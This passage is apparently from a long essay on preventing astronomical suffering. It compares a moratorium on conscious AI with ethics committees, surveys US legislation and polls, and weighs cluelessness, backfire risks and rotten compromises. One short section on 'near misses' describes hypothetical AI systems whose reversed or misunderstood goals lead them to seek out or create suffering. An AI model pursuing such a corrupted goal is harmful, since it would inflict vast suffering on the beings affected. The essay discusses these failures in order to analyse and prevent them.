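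The committee could also draw on the rules for animal experiments. Butlin and Lappas mention the "three Rs": replacing animals with something that can't suffer, reducing their number, and refining procedures so they do less harm. For the robots, this could mean trying a painless algorithm first, training fewer copies, or using the painful method for only part of the training.

The company in the story accepts a committee because it might lose the algorithm altogether if the campaigners won a ban. The modest design may therefore depend on someone credibly demanding the strict one.

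Everyone in the story also knows that the algorithm causes suffering. A real committee would have to judge whether a system suffers, and the company could reply that nobody had proved it. The committee would work best with a reliable test for suffering, but Metzinger designed the moratorium for a time when no such test exists.

### Principles and company policies

Butlin and Lappas offer guidance for the period before such a test exists. They ask research organisations to commit themselves publicly to five principles:

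- **Objectives.** Give priority to research that helps to prevent the mistreatment of conscious AI systems or to understand the benefits and risks of AI consciousness.
- **Development.** Try to build conscious systems only if this contributes significantly to those objectives, and only with effective measures to minimise suffering.
- **Phased approach.** Progress gradually, assess each system and consult outside experts before going further.
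- **Knowledge sharing.** Publish findings, except for details that would help irresponsible people to build conscious systems.
- **Communication.** Avoid overconfident claims in either direction, including chatbots that insist they couldn't possibly be conscious.

These principles are voluntary but demanding. Under them, a company that came to believe it had accidentally built a conscious system should generally pause its work and not deploy the system. Butlin and Lappas also doubt that a company could justify releasing probably conscious systems on a large scale. For such systems, the principles come close to a moratorium on commercial use, but they still allow the research that Metzinger's ban would stop.

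The obvious weakness is that a company has a strong incentive to overlook signs of consciousness in a profitable product. Butlin and Lappas suggest independent auditors who serve several competing companies, and non-executive directors to monitor compliance. They accept that such measures may fail against strong incentives, and think laws will probably become necessary. They aren't entirely independent themselves, since Conscium, a company interested in AI consciousness, funded Butlin's work on the paper, and Lappas is affiliated with Conscium.

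Anthropic has taken some steps in this direction. In 2025 it published a welfare assessment alongside its model Claude Opus 4, and later let some of its models end persistently abusive conversations. It describes its model's moral status as "deeply uncertain", according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). In April 2026 its researchers reported that structures resembling emotions influence the model's behavior, but cautioned that this doesn't show whether the model feels anything.

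These steps require little sacrifice. Letting a model leave an abusive conversation affects few customers, and if models can suffer, it may prevent some suffering. But it doesn't restrict how a company trains its models, and in the robotics example the suffering occurs during training. Under a strict reading of the moratorium, a company that calls its model's status deeply uncertain might even have to stop developing it.

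### What governments have done by late 2026

American legislators have paid more attention to whether AI systems could have rights than to whether they could suffer. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a report on these efforts, counts bills in twelve states since 2022 that would deny AI systems legal personhood, declare them not to be conscious, or do something related. Personhood is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties, which companies have as well as people. The table shows the main state laws and bills, together with a federal bill that has a different purpose:

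| Measure | Main provision | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Laws in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee | No legal personhood for AI systems | Enacted between 2022 and 2026 |
| Oklahoma House Bill 3546 | No legal personhood for AI systems | Passed the House in 2026, stalled in the Senate |
| Ohio House Bill 469 | AI systems are nonsentient for all legal purposes and can't be persons | Pending in June 2026 |
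| New York's chatbot law | Chatbots may not lead minors to believe that they are alive or have human emotions | Signed in October 2026, takes effect in January 2027 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A pause on training the most advanced systems and a permanent ban on superintelligence | In committee in both chambers of Congress |

Personhood bans have won House votes by large margins. FastDemocracy, a website that tracks legislation, records a 93 to 2 vote in Tennessee's House, and Oklahoma's House approved its bill 94 to 2. But HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that the Oklahoma bill did not pass the Senate. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, planned to bring back some of his ideas.

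Legislators support these bills for various reasons. Maynard told Public Radio Tulsa (*Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026) that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. He also feared that the maker of a self-driving car could blame the software for a crash. Ohio's sponsor cited the belief that God made humans in his own image. A similar bill in Washington State followed a local vote to give a river legal rights. It lists AI alongside weather and astronomical objects. Hardly anyone has organised against the bills, although The Regulatory Review mentions a pending court challenge to Utah's law by the Nonhuman Rights Project.

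None of the personhood laws makes it illegal to create a machine that suffers. They don't necessarily rule out protection either, since welfare laws can protect animals that aren't legal persons. Ohio's bill could do more damage because it would declare AI systems nonsentient "for all purposes" under Ohio law, according to the state's official summary (Meeker, 2025, *Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*). An ethics committee set up by the state would then have no legal basis for finding that a robot suffers, whatever the evidence.

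The Regulatory Review proposes modest changes. A law could expire after ten years unless legislators renewed it, or a new assessment by the National Academies could trigger a review. Britain already has a standing committee that advises Parliament on animal sentience as the science develops. A similar body for AI would have less power than Tomasik's committee because it couldn't refuse permission, but it could start work before anyone agreed on a test.

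New York's law regulates how chatbots present themselves to children and does not address whether chatbots have feelings. According to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, it also prohibits flattery and messages that encourage secrecy. Protecting children from manipulation is a good reason for such a rule, but if a chatbot ever did suffer, the rule would make it harder for young users to learn of it from the chatbot.

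### A ban that people want for other reasons

The federal bill could reduce artificial suffering, though that isn't its purpose. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to prevent AI from escaping human control. According to *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (The Standard), developers couldn't train or modify systems that use at least 10²⁵ computing operations in training until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. If the largest systems are the most likely to suffer, this pause would delay the risk of suffering.

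The bill would be an imperfect substitute for the moratorium. A fairly simple machine might suffer intensely, since, as Metzinger points out, consciousness needn't go together with intelligence. A small robot with a painful training method would fall below the bill's threshold. The pause on large systems would also end once the department had its rules, even if those rules ignored suffering.

The bill's prospects improved in November 2026, when Democrats won control of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. But not all Democrats support the bill, and President Trump has resisted stricter oversight of AI. If he vetoed it, supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. Supporters would also have to reintroduce the bill, because unfinished bills lapse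 when the new Congress meets in January.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, comes closer to Metzinger's aim. One of its principles is that nobody should grant AI systems legal personhood or design them "such that they deserve personhood". *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds* points out that this principle rules out designing sentient AI if sentient systems would deserve personhood. It says the main motive was probably to stop companies from shifting liability onto their products.

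According to Hardin's *Statement of shared principles on AI* (2026), the coalition behind the declaration includes faith groups, conservative media voices, labor unions and progressive organisations. Most of them probably weren't thinking about astronomical suffering. Like the agreements Sunstein describes, this one doesn't depend on shared reasons, so a measure that suffering reducers want for a narrow reason can still have broad support. But the signatories endorsed only the spirit of the principles, which cover more than thirty subjects, so we can't assume they all support a moratorium.

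### What surveys have found

Polls point the same way, with more respondents supporting a ban on developing sentient AI than legal rights for it. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) analyses surveys of American adults from 2021 and 2023, with 3,500 responses in total. In 2023, 69% supported a ban and 38% supported legal rights, although 71% thought that sentient AI systems would deserve respectful treatment.

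Published estimates of support for the ban vary. Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024* reports 62% in 2023, up from 58% in 2021, while *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports 70%. All of these figures show a majority, but the eight-point gap between 62% and 70% is as large as many changes in opinion that campaigners celebrate. It is safer to cite a range, from somewhat more than half to about two-thirds of Americans, than any single figure.

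Concern about suffering may not be the main reason. In *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 71% of respondents also supported a global ban on AI-enhanced humans, 72% supported one on robot-human hybrids, and 59% opposed uploading human minds to computers. Many people may simply dislike technologies that blur the line between humans and machines. They could still help pass a ban, but they might also support Ohio's bill, which declares AI systems nonsentient.

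AI researchers take the possibility of artificial consciousness fairly seriously. In a survey of 582 of them cited by The Regulatory Review, the median estimate was a 25–30% chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade. The chance of suffering may be lower, since an inner experience could be pleasant or neutral.

All of this is only indirect evidence about s-risks. The respondents weren't choosing between a ban and products they already used, and a different description of the ban might have changed their answers, as happens in experiments on moral framing. The surveys also don't measure how many people would prefer an ethics committee. The strict design has public support in surveys, but companies would have less reason to fight the modest one.

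### Which design would prevent more?

How much artificial suffering a ban on research would prevent depends on how conscious machines would arise. If half of this suffering would come from systems whose makers never suspected they could suffer, the ban would prevent at most 50% of it, even if everyone obeyed. If 80% would come from such systems, the ban would prevent at most 20%.

A committee that reviewed commercial systems could catch some of these accidents, but only if it could recognise them. Suppose it detects half of the suffering and prevents 60% of what it detects, for example by refusing permission or requiring a gentler method. It then prevents 30% overall, which is less than the ban achieves in the first case and more than it achieves in the second. If the committee couldn't detect suffering at all, its approval might reassure people who ought to be worried.

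The ban therefore protects better when people don't know which systems suffer, as long as they can recognise the risky research, while the committee protects better against accidents, as long as tests improve. If consciousness turns out to require a living body, neither prevents any suffering, and the ban has probably delayed more useful science. Butlin and Lappas also warn that protecting systems that can't suffer could divert resources and concern from humans.

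The modest design is currently more tractable. A global ban needs the agreement of rival governments, including any that hope to gain from breaking it, whereas a single company can adopt the voluntary principles immediately. But companies may abandon those principles, which makes them much weaker than Tomasik's committee, which has the force of law. A real committee of that kind would also need legislation, and no legislature in these examples has seriously considered one. Such a committee is probably more likely than the moratorium because companies could keep their most valuable systems, though the survey results suggest that this advantage could shrink if sentient AI became an election issue.

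The two designs also have different moral drawbacks. The moratorium would hold back scientists whose work might do no harm, and would disappoint people who hope to create happy artificial minds. The committee would sometimes approve suffering because a company had shown that it was useful, and the beings who suffered would have no say in the negotiations.

### Whether a modest measure leads to a strict one

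A suffering reducer might reject a committee for fear that legislators would then consider the problem solved. Suppose a committee that would prevent 30% of the suffering is available now, but accepting it would end all hope of a global moratorium that would prevent 50%. Refusing the committee is worthwhile only if the moratorium has more than a 60% chance of passing (0.30/0.50). Even if the moratorium would prevent 90%, it would need more than a one-in-three chance. Nothing in the record since 2021 suggests that its chance is that high, so the fear of forestalling it is a weak reason to refuse an effective committee.

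A modest measure could also lead to a stricter one. A committee would need staff who can assess AI systems, and their findings might persuade legislators to go further. California's first law on animal confinement was similarly followed by a stricter one. But scientists have had the three Rs since 1959 and still experiment on animals, and companies with approved uses would defend their permits. The terms of the permits could affect the outcome. If permits expired after a few years and companies had to prove their need again each time, a painless alternative would automatically make a permit harder to renew.

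The strict design could also lead to the modest one. Because Metzinger allows new evidence to change the moratorium, governments could begin with a ban on systems that are likely to be conscious and let a committee grant exceptions as tests improve. Adding restrictions after businesses had come to depend on free use would be harder, as with Denver's slaughterhouse.

For now, laws declaring that AI systems can't be sentient are the measures most likely to block both designs. Such laws cost companies nothing, attract large majorities and, without an expiry date, stay in force until somebody organises to repeal them. Legislators whose main concern is liability would give up little by adding a review clause, because they could keep every rule that holds companies responsible.

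## How each strategy can backfire

Both designs for preventing artificial suffering could increase it. A moratorium might leave nobody able to recognise a suffering machine, and a committee's approval might reassure people who ought to be worried. Any attempt to reduce s-risks can backfire like this. Because the stakes are so large, a small chance of backfiring can outweigh a likely benefit.

### When even the sign is unknown

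If a campaign delayed space settlement by 20 years, settlers might leave under wiser laws, which would reduce suffering, or a dictatorship might use the delay to take the lead, which would increase it. Philosophers use the word "cluelessness" for situations like this, where nobody can tell whether an action's long-term effects are good or bad overall.

Not all ignorance causes this problem. Almost any action changes who will be born in the distant future, but we have no more reason to expect those changes to do harm than good. The philosopher William MacAskill therefore treats such effects as cancelling out. The delay to space settlement is harder to judge because there are specific reasons to think it would help and specific reasons to think it would do harm, with no obvious way to weigh them.

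DiGiovanni's guide to s-risks offers two replies. One is to steer the world away from bad states that would last a very long time. A small model with invented numbers shows why this might help. Suppose a reform improves politics now, but in each decade there is a 5% chance that events turn its benefit into an equal harm, or turn the harm back into a benefit. After n decades, the expected benefit is 0.9ⁿ times its initial value, or about 35% after a century and 0.5% after five centuries. But if a powerful AI system fixed the political order in place after 20 years, 81% of the expected benefit would remain for as long as that order lasted, and reformers would need to predict the reform's effects only over those 20 years.

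The other reply is to prepare later generations to prevent s-risks, since they will know more about the dangers they face. DiGiovanni suggests writing detailed guides to risk factors and promoting norms against risking immense suffering. Baumann thinks this kind of capacity building may be the most important thing to do now. It includes keeping the movement stable and its social norms healthy, and Baumann warns against treating it as converting as many people as possible.

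### The argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni's later work is much more sceptical. In a series of essays that includes *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), DiGiovanni argues that we can picture many possible futures only vaguely and haven't thought of others at all. This unawareness goes beyond ordinary uncertainty, in which we know the possible outcomes but not which one will occur.

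DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, gives the argument three premises. First, people who want to benefit everyone impartially can justify preferring one action to another only if they have grounds to expect better consequences overall. Second, they have no such grounds if they understand the consequences too coarsely. Third, everyone's understanding of consequences across the whole universe is too coarse. DiGiovanni concludes that nobody has an impartial reason, on balance, to prefer any action to any other.

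This doesn't mean that all actions are equally good. If two actions were exactly equal, a small extra benefit would make one of them better, but if we can't compare them, we still can't say which is better after adding that benefit.

DiGiovanni supports the third premise by pointing out that altruists have often discovered considerations that reversed their view of an action. Suffering reducers have had this experience with human survival. Preventing extinction seems obviously good until one considers that survivors might spread suffering through space. It may seem good again if other civilisations would settle the same regions with even less compassion.

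DiGiovanni now thinks neither reply in the guide avoids the problem. We can't compare lasting states of the world well enough, or reliably predict which ones our efforts will bring about. Capacity building could also have large side effects on the same events.

Some invented figures for a grant to AI alignment research show how this can happen. Suppose that a future under an indifferent AI system contains 10 units of suffering, one under benevolent people contains 1, and one under a malevolent ruler contains M. The grant moves 2 percentage points of probability from the indifferent AI system to the benevolent people, and a tenth of a percentage point from the indifferent AI system to the malevolent ruler. It then reduces expected suffering by

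0.02 × (10 − 1) − 0.001 × (M − 10) = 0.19 − 0.001M.

The grant does good if M is less than 190 and harm if M is greater. If we know only that M is between 50 and 250, we can't tell whether the grant does good or harm, even though it is 20 times as likely to bring about the good future as the terrible one.

DiGiovanni still thinks some things matter, because honesty and compassion can guide people who are clueless about the total consequences of what they do. What critics of the argument should do depends on where they think it fails. Those who would set aside the effects they are clueless about should arguably work on nearer problems. Those who trust their best guess about everything should take even very strange considerations into account, such as what other civilisations might do.

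### Uncertain games with sound strategies

Vinding (2022) argues in *Radical uncertainty about outcomes need not imply (similarly) radical uncertainty about strategies* that people can often identify good strategies even when they can't predict outcomes. Chess players know not to give up pieces for nothing, though they can't foresee how a game will unfold, and politicians recognise helpful tactics without being able to predict an election campaign in detail. Vinding accepts that strategies become more uncertain as aims grow to include all sentient beings, but expects them to remain less uncertain than outcomes. In many video games, for example, gathering resources and learning more would still be good strategies if the game were a thousand times larger.

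Vinding proposes three strategies for reducing suffering: building up the movement, promoting concern for suffering, and making society more willing to cooperate. The first two mainly strengthen people who already want to reduce suffering, while the third also benefits people with other aims.

The analogy is limited because chess players learn from millions of finished games, while nobody has seen how an attempt to prevent astronomical suffering turned out. DiGiovanni would trust intuition about a strategy if people understood the mechanisms deeply and had succeeded consistently in similar cases, but thinks neither is true of the far future.

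The two have since argued about what to do when estimates conflict. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* had drawn attention to the maximality rule, under which one action is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every reasonable set of probabilities. The rule doesn't settle whether the alignment grant is good, since it is good for some values of M and bad for others.

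Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects that the maximality rule lets a single estimate veto all the others. In one example, a group of beings will be tortured for life unless someone acts, and the expected effect of acting lies somewhere between adding a nanosecond of torture and preventing all of it. The rule permits doing nothing, which Vinding finds implausible. It could also encourage extreme threats, because moderate ones would often fail to move someone who responds only when every estimate agrees.

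Vinding would let justification come in degrees. One simple measure, for a range of expected values that includes both harm and benefit, is

D = (lowest value + highest value) / (highest value − lowest value).

D is close to 1 if nearly all of the range is good and close to −1 if nearly all of it is bad. For the alignment grant, the range runs from −0.06 to 0.14, so D is 0.08/0.20 = 0.4, which moderately favors making the grant.

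But the answer depends on where the range ends. If M could be as high as 500, the lowest value falls to −0.31 and D becomes about −0.38, which is a moderate case against. This is close to DiGiovanni's main reply, that the ends of such ranges are too vague for anyone to say which side is larger. Vinding accepts that they are vague but thinks the best strategies still differ enough from the worst to allow a comparison. The measure is only an example, and Vinding's case for degrees doesn't depend on it.

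In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that it drew 76 essays and that Vinding's came joint second. The judges were Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni himself. They saw promise in the winning essays but hadn't significantly changed their minds, and a prize of up to $50,000 for a decisive answer remains open. One judge's main concern was that the range of reasonable probabilities is too fuzzy for Vinding's approach to yield an answer in practice. The same judge objected that adding the same background consequences to two actions can reverse how Vinding's formula ranks them.

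Vinding remains sceptical of long-term cluelessness but has considered in two essays what would follow if it were true. *Reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* recommends giving some weight to moral views that still provide practical advice. *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* relies on virtues instead of consequences.

If DiGiovanni is right, the problem affects cooperative and narrow strategies alike, so it gives no reason to prefer either. If Vinding is right, it makes sense to compare the dangers people have already noticed.

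### Changing one thing or many

DiGiovanni expects targeted interventions to backfire less often than broad ones because they affect only a few factors, which people can hope to understand. But targeted work usually depends on one model of how an s-risk would come about, and that model may leave out something crucial. Broad work depends less on any single model, but it changes many things at once, and some of those changes may do harm.

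Suppose a targeted project prevents 10 units of suffering if its model of the future is right and does nothing otherwise. If the model has a 30% chance of being right, the project prevents 3 units on average. A broad project changes ten social conditions, and each change has a 65% chance of preventing one unit and a 35% chance of adding one. It also prevents 3 units on average (10 × (0.65 − 0.35)).

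Suppose the reformers were overconfident. If the targeted model has only a 5% chance of being right, that project still prevents half a unit of suffering on average. If each change in the broad project has only a 45% chance of helping, that project adds one unit on average. In this example, errors about the targeted project waste effort, while errors about the broad one can make the future worse.

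Even fairly targeted work, such as alignment research, could transform who holds power. DiGiovanni considers other targeted work more robust, including researching AI designs that make destructive conflict less likely and improving coordination and security at AI companies. Someone who finds every specific story about s-risks too speculative might still prefer broad work if they think they can limit its side effects.

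Some projects combine the advantages of both. Baumann proposes research on how laws against threats and extortion could continue to apply to new kinds of actors, such as multinational companies or AI systems. This work targets one cause of suffering without requiring anyone to predict who will make the threats or why.

### How narrow work can make enemies

Vinding's worry about revenge applies most strongly to a movement that openly cares only about suffering, because its enemies know what to threaten. Baumann likewise lists severe conflict involving altruistic movements as a possible source of s-risks. A campaign to stop space settlement could provoke such a conflict, because it would give powerful people a grievance and a way to retaliate.

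The movement is probably too small today for anyone to bother threatening, but the danger would grow with its influence. The simplest precaution is to avoid making enemies. Baumann leaves out proposals that seem likely to provoke great controversy, such as trying to stop technological progress. Safeguards that take nothing from other people give them less motive for revenge, and surrogate goals could make some threats harmless.

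A backlash can do damage even if nobody makes threats. If voters come to associate concern for digital minds with an aggressive campaign, they may reject modest protections too. Baumann worries that a backlash could be permanent and could hamper later advocates. The possibility of a lasting political order makes this worse. Such an order could make a victory permanent, but a movement that was unpopular when that order took hold might never get another chance.

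Still, excessive caution can also backfire. Vinding points out that people can be too hesitant to act on their most promising strategies, just as they can be overconfident. A movement that never said anything controversial could hardly persuade anyone to care about insects or software. Because a backlash could be permanent, advocates have reason to test unpopular messages on a small scale, where they can measure the reaction and change course.

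If advocacy succeeds, a convert might act on a crude model of the world and do something disastrous, which is the risk that motivated the 2019 communication guidelines. DiGiovanni recommends teaching suffering-focused views together with a careful attitude to action, which probably slows advocacy.

### Near misses

An AI system trained to care about suffering could, through a small error, end up creating it. Researchers call this a near miss. Suffering plays an important part in the decisions of a system that is almost aligned with human values, whereas most other goals an AI system might have, such as making paperclips, involve no interest in it.

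The more weight designers give to preventing suffering, the more harm a system can do if a bug reverses that goal. Suppose a system ranks futures by V − w × S, where S is the amount of suffering, w is the weight the designers gave it, and V stands for everything else the system values. If a bug changes the minus sign to a plus, the system seeks out suffering. The bug has no effect if w is zero.

A sign error has already happened in practice. DiGiovanni recounts how researchers at OpenAI meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug led it to produce as much of that text as possible. This is only indirect evidence about s-risks, because the model had no power to do serious harm.

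A reversed sign may also be one of the easier errors to catch, since the system would behave terribly from the start. A false idea of happiness could be harder to notice. DiGiovanni describes an AI system that cares about sentient minds but misunderstands what makes them happy, so it creates as many minds as it can in a state it mistakes for happiness but that is actually suffering. The system might pass every early test if its designers shared the misunderstanding.

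Making AI systems indifferent to suffering would also be risky, since they could then cause vast suffering as a side effect. DiGiovanni counts research on designs that reduce the risk of near misses among the more robust targeted approaches. A sensible precaution would be to teach a system limits on its own conduct, such as never creating a mind in agony, instead of giving it a single quantity to minimise across the universe. A system that learned such a limit badly might fail to protect someone, but it would be less likely to pursue suffering as a goal.

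### How survival and stability can spread suffering

Cooperative reforms have the opposite weakness, since they may help people achieve things that suffering reducers fear. For example, Gloor worries that preventing a nuclear war makes space settlement more likely. Stability can also preserve bad institutions as well as good ones.

Settlement could also reduce some suffering, since settlers could help any animals that live on other planets. But DiGiovanni notes that the same settlers could also create much more suffering than they relieved. The safest approach is therefore to make future settlers more willing to help such animals without making settlement itself more likely.

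Baumann proposes better governance to address the dangers of space settlement. Space is currently "a free-for-all", which invites conflict, and a coherent set of international rules could prevent some of it. Suffering reducers who support peace and stability can therefore also work on such rules. This only partly answers the objection, because stability might come without the rules. But war is a poor alternative for suffering reducers, since it could lead to settlement by the most ruthless side.

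### Who would control an aligned AI

Alignment research could keep AI systems from creating suffering as a by-product or starting destructive conflicts. It could also give people more time to decide how to settle space responsibly.

Their decisions would depend on their values. DiGiovanni fears that people who cared little about digital minds might use aligned AI systems to create suffering on an enormous scale, and that a malevolent ruler could do even worse. A human-aligned system might also be more likely to spread sentient life than one with alien goals. Finally, partial progress on alignment could turn a complete failure into a near miss.

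In the formula for the alignment grant, optimists about alignment can point to the 2 percentage points of probability that move to a good future, while pessimists can point to M, the suffering under a malevolent ruler, which might be many times greater than under an indifferent machine. Neither side has evidence that could determine these numbers.

Besides supporting or opposing alignment work, suffering reducers can try to make it less likely to benefit the wrong people. DiGiovanni suggests stronger protection against hackers and better checks and balances inside AI companies. In the example, halving the chance that the grant helps a malevolent ruler changes the formula to 0.18 − 0.0005 × (M − 10), which raises the break-even value of M from 190 to 370. Most alignment researchers would also welcome such measures, which makes them an unusually good opportunity for cooperation.

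### Caring about more beings, and creating more of them

*Moral Circle Expansion* (Anthis 2021) argues for giving priority to widening the moral circle. This could backfire, because people who come to value a new kind of being may also want more such beings to exist.

Vinding's *Moral Circle Expansion Might Increase Future Suffering* quotes Tomasik's example of wild animals. Most people who care about them want to preserve their habitats, which also preserves hunger, disease and predation. Similarly, people who learned to value digital minds might create as many happy ones as possible and accept that some would suffer. If they had never cared, they might not have created any.

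Even a strict moral standard could permit a great deal of suffering. Vinding considers a rule that allows one day of the worst suffering for every ten years of sublime happiness. If 10³⁰ beings each lived for a century, the rule would allow more than 10²⁸ years of that suffering. A rule 10¹⁵ times stricter would still allow more than 10,000 billion years.

Near misses add to the danger. If designers train an AI system to care about more kinds of beings but make a serious error, the system might harm all of them.

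Vinding still expects a wider moral circle to do more good than harm, and thinks there is a small but significant chance that a narrower one would be better. Keeping the circle narrow relies on people leaving alone the beings they don't care about, and factory farming shows how badly that can turn out. Vinding recommends widening the circle and deepening concern for suffering at the same time, because people who care about all beings might still permit a great deal of agony, and concern for suffering that extends only to humans would miss most of the victims.

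This combination makes a cooperative project somewhat narrower and could drive away allies who want to fill the universe with happy digital minds. Advocates could avoid much of that conflict by promoting rules about how to treat digital minds without taking a position on how many there should be.

### What evidence would settle the sign

Researchers could gather some of the evidence in this table within a few years by testing AI models or tracking the effects of campaigns. Other questions, especially those about space settlement, may have no clear answer until it is too late to act.

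| Intervention | Path to benefit | Path to harm | Evidence that would settle the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | People can stop AI systems from creating suffering as a by-product | Cruel or indifferent people gain control, or a near miss occurs | Who would control aligned systems, how they would treat digital minds, and how often training reverses or distorts a goal |
| Research on conflict between AI systems | Fewer systems make or carry out terrible threats | The same knowledge makes threats more effective | Whether systems that use the research make fewer and milder threats, even against opponents who try to exploit them |
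| Moral circle expansion | Future decision-makers protect animals and digital minds | They create many more of these beings, some in agony | Whether people who come to value a kind of being also want more of them, and what suffering they would accept |
| Promoting suffering-focused ethics | More people give priority to preventing the worst outcomes | Backlash, threats against the movement, or reckless followers | Long-term studies of how converts behave and how opponents react |
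| Campaigning against space settlement | Suffering stays confined to Earth | Settlers become hostile, or only the least compassionate groups go | Whether opposition stops settlement or only changes who leads it, and whether other civilisations would settle the same regions |
| Preventing war and strengthening political institutions | Fewer atrocities and more chances to compromise | Settlement comes sooner, or a bad order becomes permanent | Whether stable societies extend protection to powerless beings before they expand |
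| Building capacity | Better-informed people can act when dangers become clearer | The movement changes its values or draws attention to harmful ideas | Whether members keep their commitments for decades, and whether new research leads them to abandon harmful projects |

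## The moral costs of compromise and of single-mindedness

Better evidence could show which interventions reduce suffering, but people could still object to how those interventions work. A compromise may require suffering reducers to accept suffering that they think nothing can outweigh. If they act on their own values alone, they may override things that other people reasonably care about.

### Bargains without the victims

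In the imagined deal over space settlement, safeguards prevent a fifth of the expected suffering, and in return suffering reducers stop opposing the settlers. The other four-fifths still happens, to beings who had no say in the deal. Bargains favor those with power, so these beings depend on others to speak for them, but nobody appointed suffering reducers to do so.

It is tempting for a suffering reducer to concede too much when negotiating safeguards, because they will meet the settlers, who may be grateful for the concessions, but never the beings in torment. A union leader who accepts a bad contract, by contrast, has to face the members afterwards. Vinding (2020) points out in *Suffering-Focused Ethics* that some future victims may be minds without bodies, which have no face, movements or screams to arouse sympathy.

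### Rotten compromises

The philosopher Margalit (2006), in *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace*, defines a rotten compromise as an agreement that establishes or maintains a political order in which cruelty and humiliation are systematic and permanent. By humiliation he means treating humans as if they weren't human. The people who suffer usually aren't parties to the agreement. Margalit (2009), in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, notes that when Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia at Munich in 1938, the Czechoslovak representatives who had come there weren't allowed to present their case. He considers most political compromises good, and thinks people can accept even shabby ones for the sake of peace.

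Margalit's main test case is the American Constitution, which allowed the import of slaves until 1808 and required free states to return people who had escaped. James Madison defended the delay in banning imports by pointing out that they could have gone on forever under the previous arrangement. Margalit thinks this comparison isn't enough and proposes a "desert generation" test, named after the Israelites who died in the wilderness before their children reached the Promised Land. An agreement fails the test if its victims have no prospect of release within about a generation. People may sacrifice their own lives for their children's future, but nobody else may impose that sacrifice on them.

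Margalit allows one exception, for a compromise that prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. But in the 2009 talk he said that people must avoid rotten compromises "come what may", a phrase he had called an overstatement in the earlier lecture. A review in the magazine Commonweal found the rule ambiguous because Margalit considers compromises with Stalin more acceptable than those with Hitler, although both ran inhuman regimes.

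Whether accepting a future with some extreme suffering would be rotten depends partly on how the suffering arises, since Margalit defines cruelty as willful. An agreement to settle space while everyone tries to prevent digital minds from suffering wouldn't be rotten merely because accidents would sometimes happen. A treaty that let one faction torture minds in its own galaxy in return for peace elsewhere would clearly be rotten, if those minds counted morally. Tomasik's ethics committee for robots is harder to classify, because the company doesn't want its robots to suffer but would knowingly make some of them suffer as a normal part of its business.

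Margalit's definition doesn't cover robots or animals, because he thinks morality rests on shared humanity. Suffering reducers would extend it to every being that can suffer. They would then have to ask whether most animal welfare laws are rotten compromises. California's Proposition 12, for example, gives hens more space in an industry that still kills them. Margalit's exception could excuse such a law if it prevents much worse treatment.

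The generation test is also hard to extend to short-lived beings. A chicken raised for meat may live for six weeks, and a digital mind might exist for only a few seconds, so almost any delay would outlast the victims. A more practical version would require a fixed date by which the suffering must end. Permits that expire after a few years come closer to meeting this requirement than permanent ones. The settlement deal has no end date, so it fails unless the exception applies.

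### What refusing does to the victims

Suppose settlement without safeguards would cause 100 units of suffering. If suffering reducers refuse the deal and have a 5% chance of stopping settlement, they should expect 95 units. If they accept it, they should expect 80 units. Someone who judges actions only by their consequences will therefore accept the deal, and will think that those who refuse are putting their own consciences ahead of the victims.

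*Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* supports this reply by arguing that the distinction between doing and allowing harm doesn't matter in the right way to the potential victims. Knowing that suffering reducers had refused to sign a compromise would not help a mind in agony.

Margalit's exception may not cover this case, since 95 units is worse than 80 but not obviously "much worse". If the safeguards prevented 90% of the suffering, the choice would be between 95 units and 10, and the exception would apply much more clearly.

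Refusing might also lead to a better offer. Suppose there is a chance q that the settlers respond with safeguards that prevent 60% of the suffering, leaving 40 units, and that otherwise the contest goes ahead. Refusal then leads to 40q + 95(1 − q) units on average, which is less than 80 if q is greater than about 27%. A consequentialist could therefore refuse a weak deal too, though only as a bargaining tactic.

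Signing has another drawback that these sums don't include. Margalit observes that a compromise can legitimize the other side's point of view. People who have signed an agreement that permits four-fifths of the suffering may find it harder to campaign against that suffering. They could reduce this problem by stating in the agreement that they still consider the permitted suffering wrong and will keep arguing for stronger rules.

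### Honesty about aims

Stating this openly is also more honest. Margalit quotes Immanuel Kant's principle that no peace treaty is valid if it tacitly reserves matter for a future war. If suffering reducers announce that they will go on arguing for stronger safeguards, the settlers know what they are agreeing to, but if they sign while secretly planning to stop the ships, they have obtained the settlers' consent by deception.

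People can promote a shared aim for different reasons without being deceptive. Those who support a peace treaty, for example, all get the treaty they wanted, whatever their reasons. They don't have to explain their whole moral outlook to each other, though they should answer truthfully if asked.

A hidden aim becomes deceptive when it changes what the other side is agreeing to. Suppose a donor pays for research on cooperation between AI systems because they hope it will prevent human extinction. If the researchers spend the money on reducing torture in futures where humanity is already extinct, the donor hasn't got what they paid for. A useful test is whether the ally's own aims would give them reason to withdraw if they knew the truth. Someone who wants to ban conscious machines for religious reasons might dislike learning that negative utilitarians want the same ban. But they would still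 be getting the ban they wanted, so their dislike doesn't show that anyone has deceived them.

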